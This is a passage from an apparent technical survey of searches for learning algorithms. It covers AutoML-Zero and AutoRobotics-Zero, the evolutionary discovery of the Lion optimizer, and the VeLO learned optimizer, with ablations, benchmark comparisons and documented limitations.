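The CIFAR-10 lead of 1.84 points is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.10 points for the evolved program and 0.17 for the network. The evolved program also leads on three datasets that were not used in the search, which is good evidence that it generalizes, though the tasks are all of one type. The baselines are weak by the standards of image recognition. Good image classifiers use convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the whole picture, and the search space cannot express convolutions.

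The winning program is not a neural network with a hidden layer. Without its noise term, it computes

o = xᵀWx

which is a weighted sum of the products of every pair of inputs. A linear model can respond to one feature or another, but this model can also respond to two features occurring together. It has a single weight matrix, so its gradient is just the error times the products of the inputs, and no error has to travel back through a layer. The program that the paper presents as rediscovered backpropagation came from the restricted run with teacher networks.

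The winning program has three other features, which researchers already knew in some form:

- It adds random noise to the input and subtracts the same noise from a second copy, then multiplies the two copies in the formula above.
- It divides the gradient by its length. Since the program sees one example at a time, the size of the error cancels out and only its sign remains, so an example that is slightly wrong moves the weights as far as one that is badly wrong.
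- It makes its final predictions with the sum of all the weight matrices it had during training. For a choice between two classes, the sum gives the same answers as the average, and averaging weights is an established technique.

The last of these depends on the evaluation loop not running Learn during validation. At the end of each Predict, the program replaces its weights with the running sum, and at the start of Learn it restores the current weights. The two functions alternate during training, so the swap has no effect then, but during validation the sum stays in place.

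When the researchers removed these features one at a time and retuned the constants, accuracy fell by 4.11 points without the summed weights, 1.46 without the products and 1.20 without the normalized gradient. Removing the noise lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points, hardly more than the variation between runs.

In one experiment that Real and colleagues describe in their post, the first successful programs were linear models with hard-coded weights. Gradient descent appeared later, in a flawed version that further mutations soon corrected. So even this search found stored answers first, and learning replaced them once it scored better. The researchers also concede that the method had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

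### Different tasks, different additions

Real and colleagues also started experiments from the working neural network above, instead of from empty programs, to test whether the type of task influences what evolves. They ran each experiment 30 times and compared it with 30 control runs on ordinary tasks.

| Type of task | What evolved | Experiment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples (80 instead of 800) | Random noise inside the ReLU | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
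| Short training (10 passes through the data instead of 100) | A step size that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes instead of two | A step size computed from the average of the weights | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first result makes sense because noise is a common way to prevent a model from memorizing a small dataset, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0005, while an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.005, which is still unlikely to be chance. One program shrinks its step size by starting at 0.37 and replacing the number with its arctangent after every example, which gives 0.354, then 0.341, and about 0.014 after the 8,000 training steps. A person would be unlikely to write the schedule this way, but reducing the step size over time is standard practice.

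The researchers do not know why ten classes favour a step size based on the weights, but the controls make it clear that the task caused the change. The search can therefore produce a reliable effect that nobody understands. All three results modify a supplied learner, so they are evidence that evolution can adapt a learning algorithm, but not that it can find one.

### A step size that fits by accident

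An evolved program can learn properly and still depend in a hidden way on the tasks used in the search. Real and colleagues found programs that used the length of a vector as the step size, as in s2 = norm(v1), only because that length happened to be about right on those small tasks. They call this problem hyperparameter coupling, a hyperparameter being a setting, such as the step size, that people normally tune.

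Suppose the vector holds inputs scaled to a typical size of 1. With 16 inputs, its length is about √16 = 4. With the 3,072 inputs of a full-size image, it is about 55, so the step size becomes almost 14 times larger and training may diverge. Tuning the constants does not solve this, because the step size is no longer a constant.

The researchers had to read the evolved code, find such lines and replace them with ordinary constants, which they could then tune. This restored the accuracy, but it was slow manual work. The process was therefore not fully automatic, since a person had to work out which parts of a program were general and which were accidents of the proxy tasks. Testing on several sizes of task during the search would presumably remove some of these accidents, but it would take more computation.

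### What remained fixed

AutoML-Zero supplies less than the searches of the 1990s did, because it gives a program no network, gradient or error. It still supplies a learning step, the Learn function, but this function is empty and a program may ignore it.

The format also excludes techniques that compare the examples in a batch, because programs see one example at a time. Programs have no loops and cannot define their own functions, so the search would have to discover every layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge both limits as a remaining human bias.

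### A successor without a Learn function

The later search for the optimizer Lion, covered in its own section, also uses regularized evolution but looks only for the weight update. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023) searches for programs that compute mathematical functions and do not learn. *RecRSI* (2026), a paper on recommendation algorithms, places AutoML-Zero in a line of work that continues with systems where a language model writes the candidate programs.

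AutoRobotics-Zero bears most directly on whether a search can produce learning without a dedicated learning function. In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) evolved programs that control a simulated four-legged robot. Each program has one function that sets its memory at the start of an episode and another, GetAction, that reads the sensors and moves the motors at each step. It has no Learn function and never receives a reward or a correct answer while it runs. The reward serves only as fitness for the outer loop. However, the memory persists from step to step, so a program can store what it has observed.

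The robot has to walk forward at one metre per second. At a random moment, all the motors in one randomly chosen leg stop working. No sensor reports the failure, so the program has to infer it from the way the body moves. The researchers also allowed up to six extra functions that run only when a condition holds. The search determines how many there are and what they contain.

Only runs with these conditional functions produced a controller that could cope with the loss of any leg, and it took 20 repeats of the experiment to get one. The best controller has 608 parameters and fits in fewer than 40 lines of code. It stayed upright whichever leg failed, although it had trouble moving forward after losing the front left one. Of two neural networks that the researchers trained for comparison, one could cope with the loss of only one particular leg and the other with none. These networks had small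 layers of 32 units, and the researchers stopped training them after a million trials because of time, so the comparison is weak evidence of what larger networks could do.

Whether the controller learns is debatable. It reduces its 37 sensor readings to a single number and compares it with two internal values that rise and fall rhythmically, which gives four possible states. When a leg fails, the pattern of states changes and the motor commands change almost immediately. Kelly and colleagues conjecture that the pattern triggers the response. If so, the program may be recognizing one of a few familiar failures and switching to a response that had already evolved. It would meet the definition of an inner learner, because it uses data from the current episode to do better, but only within the few situations the outer loop had covered.

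The team studied adaptation more closely in a simpler simulation, where a cart must keep a pole upright while the track tilts, the motor weakens or the joint gets stiffer. Only programs evolved under these changes could handle them. As with the teacher networks, the search found adaptive programs when the tasks required them.

In one exception, the team evolved programs under constant conditions but hid the positions of the cart and the pole and added drifting noise to the motor. These programs coped reasonably well with all the changes, which were new to them, scoring at least 700 of a possible 1,000. Kelly and colleagues describe the result as preliminary. It suggests that uncertainty about the state of the world can favour adaptation even when the task itself does not change.

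Success alone does not prove that a program is learning. A control experiment erased some programs' memory at every step, so they could not use earlier observations. These programs failed when the conditions changed gradually and at the same time, but some succeeded when the changes were sudden, which means that a fixed response was good enough.

One program for the gradual changes is short enough to analyse completely. It has 11 fixed parameters and three stored numbers, which combine past observations and actions. Kelly and colleagues prove that it is a generalized form of a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The accumulated total lets the controller compensate for a constant disturbance it cannot measure, such as a tilted track. The search found this principle without being directed to it. The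 program has no separate learning step, and all its adaptation takes place in the three stored numbers.

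## Lion: an optimizer found by searching over programs

AutoML-Zero searched for both a model and a way to train it, and had only enough compute for tiny tasks. A narrower search keeps the network and backpropagation fixed and looks only for the formula that turns gradients into weight changes. Google researchers ran two large searches of this kind. The first, in 2017, filled in formulas of a fixed shape. The second, in 2023, evolved free-form programs and produced Lion, which optimizer benchmarks now include alongside hand-designed methods.

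### Formulas with a fixed shape

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built every candidate from one template:

w ← w − α · b(u₁(a₁), u₂(a₂))

The ingredients a₁ and a₂ come from a list that includes the gradient, its square and cube, running averages of all three, the signs of the gradient and of its average, and complete Adam steps. The functions u₁ and u₂ each take one number and might, for example, return its square root, and b combines the two results, for example by multiplying them. The outcome can serve as an ingredient in another round, up to four rounds. The team used only part of the list at a time, which typically left between 10⁶ and 10¹¹ possible formulas.

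A recurrent network wrote each formula by choosing its parts. The formula was then used to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out images served as the network's reward. With 100 workers running on ordinary processors, a search usually took less than a day.

The formulas kept returning to the product sign(g) · sign(m), which is 1 when the gradient agrees in direction with its running average and −1 when it does not. Two rules came out of this:

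PowerSign: w ← w − α · e^(sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

AddSign: w ← w − α · (1 + sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

If the gradient is 2, PowerSign replaces it with 5.4 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and with 0.74 when they have opposite signs. AddSign replaces it with 4 and 0 respectively.

Some of the gains carried over to much larger models. PowerSign raised the score of Google's translation system from 24.5 to 25.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, although engineers had tuned that system for Adam. On a small language-modelling task, Adam did better, with a perplexity of 63.3 against 64.8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

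PowerSign and AddSign did less well in a later test. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained two sizes of vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, on the ImageNet photographs. The two optimizers scored 1.2 to 1.6 points below AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, separately from the gradient step. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the template, which supplies running averages ready-made, so no formula can change how they are computed. Changing that computation turned out to be essential to Lion.

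### One function to fill in

The search by Chen and colleagues evolves a single function, which an ordinary training loop calls at every step. The function receives the weights w, the gradient g, a learning-rate value lr from a fixed schedule, and two memory variables that start at zero. It returns the update and the new contents of the memory. The loop runs backpropagation before calling the function, so this search is given much more of the learning step than AutoML-Zero, whose Learn function starts empty. AdamW also needs two memory variables, so no discovered optimizer can use more memory than AdamW.

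The function can have any number of statements. Each applies one of 45 mathematical functions (an appendix lists 43) to variables or constants. Most are element-wise operations such as addition, the square root, the sign and the hyperbolic cosine. A few work on whole arrays, such as the length of a vector. One is a blend that makes running averages compact to write:

interp(x, y, a) = (1 − a)x + ay

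Conditions, loops and new functions brought no improvement in early trials, and the researchers left them out.

The outer loop is regularized evolution, as in AutoML-Zero, with a population of 1,000 and samples of two. The mutations are similar, except that none replaces a whole function at once. Every program in the population starts as AdamW instead of empty. This version of AdamW has nine statements and omits the bias correction and the small constant ε.

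The search was given a head start because there are about 3 × 10²⁷ possible programs of nine statements, with five variables and two arguments per statement, even before choosing constants. The team scored more than two million random programs on a small proxy task, and the best was far worse than AdamW. To check whether the search was merely tuning, they also let evolution change only AdamW's constants. The full search clearly beat both random search and constant tuning, though each of them had four times as much compute.

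### Checking programs without running them

Each score is expensive. For vision, a candidate trains a three-layer transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, and for language a two-layer transformer, which takes up to 20 minutes on a TPU V2, one of Google's machine-learning chips. The researchers therefore inspect every program before running it, a step they call abstract execution. It replaces the numbers with labels and passes through the statements three times:

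1. It tracks the type and shape of every variable. If a statement does not fit, the search mutates the parent again until it gets a valid program.
2. It gives each input and function a code and combines the codes along the way, so the result identifies how the program computes its outputs. If an earlier program had the same code, the search reuses its score.
3. It records which statements each output depends on and skips the rest.

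Abstract execution takes almost no compute, whereas AutoML-Zero's duplicate check had to run each program briefly. By the end of a search, about 89% of programs matched an earlier one, which cut the compute needed roughly tenfold, and about 70% of statements had no effect on the output. As in AutoML-Zero, the search keeps these statements for later mutations to use.

Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and scored 20,000 to 30,000 of them, using 100 chips for about 72 hours. At three evaluations per chip per hour, that makes 21,600 evaluations, which is within the range scored. Results varied a lot between runs, so the team ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program found. The searches took about 3,000 TPU V2 days in total.

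### When better scores mean worse optimizers

Chen and colleagues' target tasks can be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies and take days on 512 newer chips. To find when meta-overfitting begins, they tracked how each run's best program performed on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy and looked for the point where its performance began to fall.

One run began to overfit to the proxy task after about 15% of the search, and another only after 90%. Of 50 runs, half overfitted early and the rest at widely varying points later in the search. Runs that overfitted later tended to yield optimizers that worked better on the larger task. The fitness curve doesn't show when overfitting begins, so a researcher who looked only at proxy results would choose the most overfitted program.

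Their remedy is a funnel. Programs with high fitness go on to a task ten times larger than the proxy, those that beat the baseline there go on to one a hundred times larger, and so on. Most candidates drop out early, so the larger tests run only a few times. Because the larger tasks are part of the selection, good results on them no longer count as tests on unseen tasks. The evidence for generalization has to come from the models the team trained afterwards.

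In the last stage, the researchers simplified the programs, partly because they expected simpler ones to generalize better. They automatically removed statements that had no effect, then removed those that made little difference, and finally rewrote what remained by hand.

### From 21 statements to Lion

The raw program that became Lion has 21 statements. Eight do nothing, including one that subtracts a variable from itself and another that takes the tangent of a constant. Without them, and with the learning rate factored out, the program looks like this:

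| Statements | What they do | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| g = clip(g, lr) | shortens the gradient if its length exceeds lr | removed after tests |
| g = arcsin(g) | hardly changes small numbers | removed after tests |
| m = interp(g, v, 0.9) | computes 0.1g + 0.9v | kept |
| m2 = m * m, abs_m = sqrt(m2), update = m / abs_m | divide m by its own size | replaced by sign(m) |
| v = interp(g, m, 1.109) | updates the memory | rewritten |
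| wd = w * 0.4602, update = update + wd | add weight decay | kept, with an adjustable constant |
| m = cosh(update) | stores a value that the next call overwrites | removed |
| lr = lr * 0.0002, update = update * lr | scale the step | kept, with an adjustable constant |

The three statements in the fourth row compute the sign of m, because √(m²) is the absolute value of m, and m divided by its absolute value is 1 or −1. The automatic check would not detect this because it compares which functions a program calls, not what they compute.

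The memory update looks odd because a blend with a constant above 1 overshoots. Writing a = 0.9 and b for the second constant, and substituting the first blend into the second, gives:

v_new = (1 − b)g + b[(1 − a)g + av] = (1 − ab)g + ab · v

The two blends are therefore one running average with the constant ab. Chen and colleagues round b to 1.1, so ab = 0.99. In the raw evolved program, the constants are 0.90 and 1.109, and their product is about 0.998. (The cleaned-up listing shows the first constant as 0.899, which would give 0.997.) The rounding shortens the averaging window about fivefold, from more than 500 steps in the raw program to about 100 in the published optimizer.

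Some of the human edits change nothing, such as removing the cosh line. Removing clip is a real change, because clipping makes a step with an unusually large gradient count for less in the average. The only justification for it is that quality did not drop. After the edits, and with m now standing for the memory, Lion reads:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − α(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Lion is short for *EvoLved Sign Momentum*.

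### The same gradients in Adam and Lion

If Adam and Lion use the same α, they move every weight by the same amount on the first step, because Adam's bias-corrected averages then reduce to g divided by |g|. Their updates differ once the averages include earlier gradients. The table below shows how much each optimizer subtracts from each of three weights late in training, as a multiple of α, with the same stored average m for both and no weight decay.

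| Weight | Stored m | Stored v (Adam only) | New gradient | Adam | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gradients | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Noisy gradients | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Sudden reversal | 0.1 | 0.05 | −2 | −0.47 | −1 |

For the noisy weight, Adam computes m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and v = 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 5, so its step is 0.8 / √5 ≈ 0.36 times α. Lion also gets c = 0.8 but keeps only its sign, so it always moves by the full α, even where erratic gradients make Adam shorten its steps.

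The third weight shows why Lion has two constants. Both optimizers first follow the sudden gradient of −2. Suppose the next gradient is 0.1 again. Adam's average, which had dropped to −0.11, recovers only to −0.089, so Adam keeps moving the weight the wrong way. Lion multiplied the outlier by only 0.01 when adding it to its memory, which is therefore 0.079. This makes c 0.081, so Lion reverses direction immediately.

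Lion moves every weight by the full α, so its total step is longer than Adam's at the same α, and it needs a smaller α. For one vision transformer, Chen and colleagues used α = 0.001 and λ = 1 with AdamW, and α = 0.0001 and λ = 10 with Lion. The product αλ, which sets how fast weights decay, is the same in both.

Weight decay in Lion also has the unusual effect of bringing every weight into the range from −1/λ to 1/λ. The sign term in the update always has size 1 and the decay term has size λ|w|, so when |w| exceeds 1/λ, the decay term is larger and the weight shrinks whatever the gradient is. Inside the range, a weight can come to rest only where its smoothed gradient is close to zero. At the edge, where the two terms can cancel, it can rest only if the gradient keeps pushing it outwards. These are the conditions for a minimum of the loss among all networks whose weights stay in the range.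 With small steps and little noise, Lion thus minimizes the loss under a hard limit of 1/λ on the size of each weight. For λ = 10 the limit is 0.1. For the λ = 0.01 that the team used on its largest language model, the limit is 100, which hardly restricts the weights.

### What the first tests found

Lion's clearest gains were in vision. A vision transformer with 87 million weights reached 77.44% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW. In the best cases, Lion matched AdamW's accuracy on very large image collections with a third to a fifth of the compute. In models that generate images, it reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps.

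Chen and colleagues suggest that the sign operation adds noise, which discourages memorizing. A vision transformer trained with Lion had a higher training loss than the same model trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61), but it did better on new images. When they added random noise to the trained weights, the loss rose to 1.37 for Lion and 3.74 for AdamW. The Lion network had therefore settled in a flatter region, which often goes with better generalization. These measurements come from one model, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

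Lion's advantage is smaller in some settings. Strong augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, reduced its lead on the same network from 1.96 points to 0.65. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the lead was 0.11 points. The team also trained language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on text from a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Lion scored slightly higher on a set of language tasks, but the researchers concede that perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure. They note that the ties occurred on massive, high-quality datasets.

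Lion's advantage also depends on batch size. The vision transformer did best with batches of 256 images under AdamW and 4,096 under Lion, and with batches of 32,000 Lion led by 2.5 points. Lion's developers expect no benefit below 64. A simple case suggests why larger batches help. Suppose the true gradient is 0.05, Lion's memory has averaged it correctly, and each small batch adds noise of either 1 or −1. Then c is 0.15 or −0.05, so half of Lion's steps go the wrong way and the weight makes no net progress. A batch 16 times larger cuts the noise to a quarter, so c becomes 0.075 or 0.025 and every step goes the right way. Adam's steps vary in size as well as sign, so over many small batches the errors cancel and the weight drifts slowly in the right direction.

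Lion's one undisputed benefit is that it uses less memory than AdamW, because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Each average takes about 4 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights at full precision, according to the optimizer survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026). Lion's steps also ran 2 to 15% faster in the original tests. Google uses Lion in a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

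### What other groups found

Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* that people who propose an optimizer are usually better at tuning it than at tuning its competitors. They also note that two earlier independent comparisons had found Lion roughly level with AdamW on small language models. They tuned AdamW, Lion and a third optimizer, Sophia, separately on models with 50 million weights, and then trained models with 2.7 billion. All three performed similarly. Lion needed the fewest GPU hours, but the AdamW models did best on the language benchmarks.

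Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much data each optimizer needs to reach a given loss, retuning every optimizer for each model size and training length. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size, though, and the largest model they trained with it had only about 520 million weights. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a comparison that gave both the same value would be unfair to one of them.

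Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) report the least favourable result for Lion in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for which they trained 2,900 models. On a model with 124 million weights, Lion did poorly with small batches but improved greatly with larger ones. It also beat AdamW at this size when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. At 720 million weights, Lion fell clearly behind, even with batches of a million tokens. It also diverged at high learning rates that other optimizers could use.

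That last finding conflicts with the original claim that Lion is less sensitive to its settings than AdamW, a claim based on a single vision transformer. Schlotthauer and colleagues also found Lion sensitive around its best learning rate. The evidence on large language models remains mixed. Chen and colleagues saw no loss of quality in a model with 7.5 billion weights, but they compared Lion with Adafactor and used batches of three million tokens, so their result does not directly contradict the others. Lion looks like a reasonable substitute for AdamW when memory is limited and batches are large, but its big gains in vision have not carried over to language. Ranganath still describes AdamW as the reference optimizer for most language model training.

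### Discovery or recombination

Every part of Lion existed before the search. Hand-designed optimizers had used the sign of the gradient since at least 1993, and the best-known modern one, signSGD, has a version with momentum:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

w ← w − α · sign(m)

When β₁ = β₂, Lion is identical to this rule, because c equals the new m. The search added the gap between the two constants, which gives the current gradient ten times as much weight in the step as in m. NAdam, a hand-designed variant of Adam, already blended the current gradient into the step, but it used a single constant for both the step and m.

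Chen and colleagues tested how much the gap is worth by training two vision transformers with a single constant, 0.9 or 0.99.

| Optimizer | Smaller transformer | Larger transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| Signs with one constant, 0.9 | 78.23% | 79.54% |
| Signs with one constant, 0.99 | 78.19% | 79.90% |

On images, the small change that the search made to signSGD with momentum, a known method, is worth about one point. Without it, the method loses to AdamW. The change mattered less in the language experiments of Semenov and colleagues, where Lion and signSGD with momentum were both weak at small batch sizes, improved at larger ones and had trouble at 720 million weights.

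The raw program also still resembles AdamW, from which it evolved. AdamW divides the average gradient by the square root of an average of squared gradients, m/√v. The evolved program divides it by the square root of its own square, m/√(m²), which gives the sign of m, even though the search vocabulary included a sign function.

Other runs produced programs closer to known optimizers. One replaces the squared gradient with the squared difference between the gradient and its running average, which is the idea behind AdaBelief, published in 2020. The team found this program by stopping the search early. They also found one this way that they describe as the same as AdaGrad, an older optimizer that divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That program blends its stored value v with v + g², where g is the gradient, in the proportion 0.0015. The result is v + 0.0015g², so v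 is a running sum, as in AdaGrad. But the program also caps v at π, which AdaGrad does not do, so after enough steps the sum stops growing.

Rediscoveries like these are good evidence that the search works, but weak evidence that it can find algorithms very different from its starting point. A search that starts from AdamW is likely to find AdamW's known relatives, much as the language model in the comparison by Goldie and colleagues started from Adam and ended up near it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favours algorithms similar to the popular ones.

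The vocabulary sets a harder limit on what the search can find. Its 45 functions treat an array either entry by entry or as one long vector, and none multiplies two matrices. The search could not have found Muon or Soap, however long it ran, because these two hand-designed optimizers multiply gradients by matrices. They were the fastest optimizers in the tests by Wen and colleagues, needing up to 1.4 times less data than AdamW, though the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

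## VeLO and optimizers that are themselves neural networks

A neural network can represent many update rules that the Lion search could not express. Because its weights are numbers, an outer loop can improve the rule gradually instead of waiting for a useful mutation, but nobody can read the resulting rule line by line, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion's program.

Andrychowicz and colleagues revived this approach in 2016 with a small recurrent network, but it failed when the model it was training used a different activation function from the one in meta-training. VeLO ("versatile learned optimizer"), which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built at Google, is the most compute-intensive attempt to overcome this kind of failure. They treated the problem as a shortage of training tasks, so they meta-trained VeLO on a very large number of small ones, using about 4,000 TPU-months.

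### A large network that sets up a tiny one

An optimizer does its arithmetic for every weight at every step, so a learned optimizer has to be small or it slows training down. But in tests by Metz and colleagues, small networks with fixed weights lacked the capacity to do well on many kinds of task. VeLO therefore uses two networks of very different sizes.

A model stores its weights in arrays called tensors, such as the matrix of connections between two layers. At each training step, VeLO runs a 512-unit LSTM, a recurrent network that can retain information over many steps, once for each tensor. It also runs a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, once for each weight. VeLO has a bank of 256 of these tiny networks, and the LSTM outputs the proportions in which to blend them for each tensor at that step. A model with 10 million weights in 50 tensors therefore needs 50 runs of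 the LSTM and 10 million runs of the tiny network per step, so enlarging the LSTM adds almost nothing to the total computation for a large model.

The change to a weight is

Δw = 0.001 · d · e^(0.001c) · ‖w‖

where d is the tiny network's output for that weight, c is a number that the LSTM outputs for the whole tensor, and ‖w‖ is the length of the tensor's weights taken as one long vector. (The tiny network has a second output, a magnitude, which the printed formula leaves out.)

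The inputs show how much the designers supplied. Both networks use running averages of the gradient over three time scales and a running average of its square, which are the ingredients of momentum and Adam. The LSTM also receives the recent trend of the training loss and the position in the run, in the form

tanh(10(t/T − s))

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and s takes nine values from 0.03 to 1.1. For s = 0.9, this number stays near −1 for most of the run, reaches 0 when 90% of the steps are done and ends at 0.76. VeLO can therefore behave differently near the end, but only if the user states T in advance.

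VeLO takes about 46 times as long to update each weight as plain gradient descent. Metz and colleagues calculate that it would still add only about 2% to the training time of a language model with 540 billion weights, spread over 3,072 chips, because the other computations take much longer. In their own experiments, the overhead ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of the training time, and VeLO needed about twice as much memory as Adam.

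### Learning from pairs of complete runs

The outer loop adjusts VeLO's weights, φ, to minimize L(φ), the training loss of the model it trains, measured after the last step. Most earlier work minimized the average loss over the run. Metz and colleagues found that minimizing the final loss produced better final models, although the loss can stall or rise partway through a run.

Andrychowicz and colleagues computed the gradient of their objective by running backpropagation through the training steps. If w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_N are the successive weights of the trained model, the gradient is a sum over all the steps k at which φ had an influence:

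dL/dφ = Σₖ (∂L/∂w_N) · (∂w_N/∂w_N₋₁) ⋯ (∂wₖ₊₁/∂wₖ) · (∂wₖ/∂φ)

The long product in the middle causes the trouble. In the line-fitting example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − 5α at each step, so every factor in the product is 1 − 5α. Over 100 steps, the product is about 10⁻³⁰ for α = 0.1 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for α = 0.5. The early steps have no measurable influence on the gradient in the first case and dominate it in the second.

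The objective can also have cliffs. Taking 100 steps from w = 0 leaves a loss of 0.0004 with α = 0.39 and about 170,000 with α = 0.41. The exact slope at one point near such a cliff gives little guidance on how to adjust α.

Evolution strategies avoid both problems, because they use only the final losses and estimate the slope of a smoothed objective, averaged over a neighbourhood of size σ around φ. VeLO's version tries every random perturbation εᵢ in both directions:

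∇L ≈ (1/(2σn)) · Σᵢ εᵢ · [L(φ + σεᵢ) − L(φ − σεᵢ)]

Here n is the number of pairs. A one-dimensional case shows why pairing helps. Suppose L = 100 + 3φ, so the true slope is 3, and let φ = 0 and σ = 0.1. Without pairing, the perturbation ε = 1 gives the estimate 100.3 / 0.1 = 1,003, and ε = −1 gives −997. These average to 3, but each one alone is far from the true slope. A single pair gives (100.3 − 99.7) / 0.2 = 3. Metz and colleagues also gave both runs of a pair the same starting weights and the same batches of data, so that less of the difference between them came from chance.

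Each gradient estimate requires two complete training runs. Stopping the runs early would save compute but would not give the final loss. Since some tasks produce much larger losses than others, the outer loop rescales the gradient from each task to length 1 before averaging. Metz and colleagues concede that this leaves the outer loop without a well-defined objective, and that an update can occasionally point in the wrong direction. Rescaling the gradients nevertheless worked better than rescaling the losses by hand.

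### Tasks by the thousand, and a month of steering

No large collection of training tasks existed, so the team wrote a program to generate them. The tasks come from nine families, which include training several kinds of small image classifiers, networks that compress and reconstruct images, language models, and other learned optimizers. Within a family, the program varies the width, depth, dataset, batch size and activation function. A typical classifier has up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units and receives images between 4 and 32 pixels wide. The activation functions include sine and cosine, which practitioners rarely use.

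To make the tasks more varied, the generator may also rescale the weights, lower the numerical precision or delay gradients by several steps. Some tasks take thousands of times longer than others, so a separate network predicts each task's running time, and the generator rejects most of the slow ones.

Meta-training took about a month on up to 4,000 chips, many of them idle and spread around the world. Metz and colleagues adjusted the process by hand as it ran. They began with the smallest tasks and switched to larger ones when they noticed meta-overfitting. When VeLO started to diverge on some evaluation tasks, they returned to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks per update. They then found VeLO did badly on long runs and raised the maximum run length from 20,000 steps to 200,000. They describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they had the resources to do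 it only once.

### What the developers measured

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that resemble the meta-training tasks but have more conventional designs. For each task, they trained a model for 10,000 steps with VeLO and asked how many steps Adam would need to reach the same loss. If Adam needed 40,000 steps, the speed-up was 4. Adam used the best of about 15 learning rates for each task, while VeLO ran once, without tuning.

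VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times faster on about half, and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. It also beat NAdamW, a flexible variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, even though the team had tried 1,000 settings of NAdamW for each task.

The comparison with Adam flatters VeLO in one respect. Adam ran at a constant learning rate, whereas VeLO can reduce its steps towards the end, which usually lowers the final loss. An appendix contains a harder comparison, on a wider set of tasks and apparently against a yardstick that includes Adam with a decaying learning rate. A selection of the speed-ups:

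| Optimizer | Settings tried per task | Worst 5% of tasks (at or below) | Median | Best 25% (at or above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, constant learning rate | 14 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| NAdamW | 1,000 | 1.07 | 1.75 | 2.94 |
| VeLO | 1 | 0.02 | 2.18 | 3.87 |

VeLO's median advantage shrinks to about a factor of two, and VeLO makes almost no progress on its worst tasks. NAdamW has no such failures at its best setting, but finding that setting takes 1,000 runs.

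VeLO also did well on some models unlike those in meta-training. It matched or outperformed tuned Adam on five of six tasks from an early version of the MLCommons benchmark, a public suite for comparing training algorithms. A model that predicts the energies of crystals did better after 46,000 steps with VeLO than after 184,000 steps with the method then in use. On small transformers, batches could be about ten times larger with VeLO than with Adam before results suffered, but this advantage disappeared in a language model with 100 million weights.

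### Where it breaks down

Metz and colleagues report four kinds of failure, all on tasks far from those in meta-training.

VeLO's best-known weakness is its performance on large models. It fell behind its competitors on models with more than about 500 million weights, and few of the meta-training tasks were even a twentieth as large. A language model with 8 billion weights was unstable under VeLO and ended up worse than with an untuned Adafactor, which processed a quarter as much text per step. Even a 100-million-weight language model diverged in many runs because its activations kept growing. VeLO's steps are proportional to the norm of the weights, so growth in the weights probably also causes further growth. A little weight decay solved the divergence but added a setting that the user might have to tune.

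The second limit is about 200,000 steps, the longest run in meta-training. On the crystal task, VeLO was well ahead up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 steps or more produced worse models than shorter runs.

VeLO also has trouble with models that are already partly trained, because every inner loop in meta-training started from random weights. In tests on 620 tasks, the team split training into two consecutive VeLO runs. Continuing past the number of steps VeLO had been given was the worst of five options in 52% of cases. Restarting VeLO from scratch often made the loss rise sharply before it partly recovered. The same happened when VeLO took over from another optimizer. This matters because people routinely fine-tune existing models.

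VeLO's fourth failure was in reinforcement learning, for which other researchers have meta-trained specialized rules. The team used VeLO to train a controller for a simulated four-legged body. With one standard method, the controller learned to walk but earned much less reward than it did with Adam. When evolution strategies supplied the gradients, it learned only to stand still.

### Four workloads in Edinburgh

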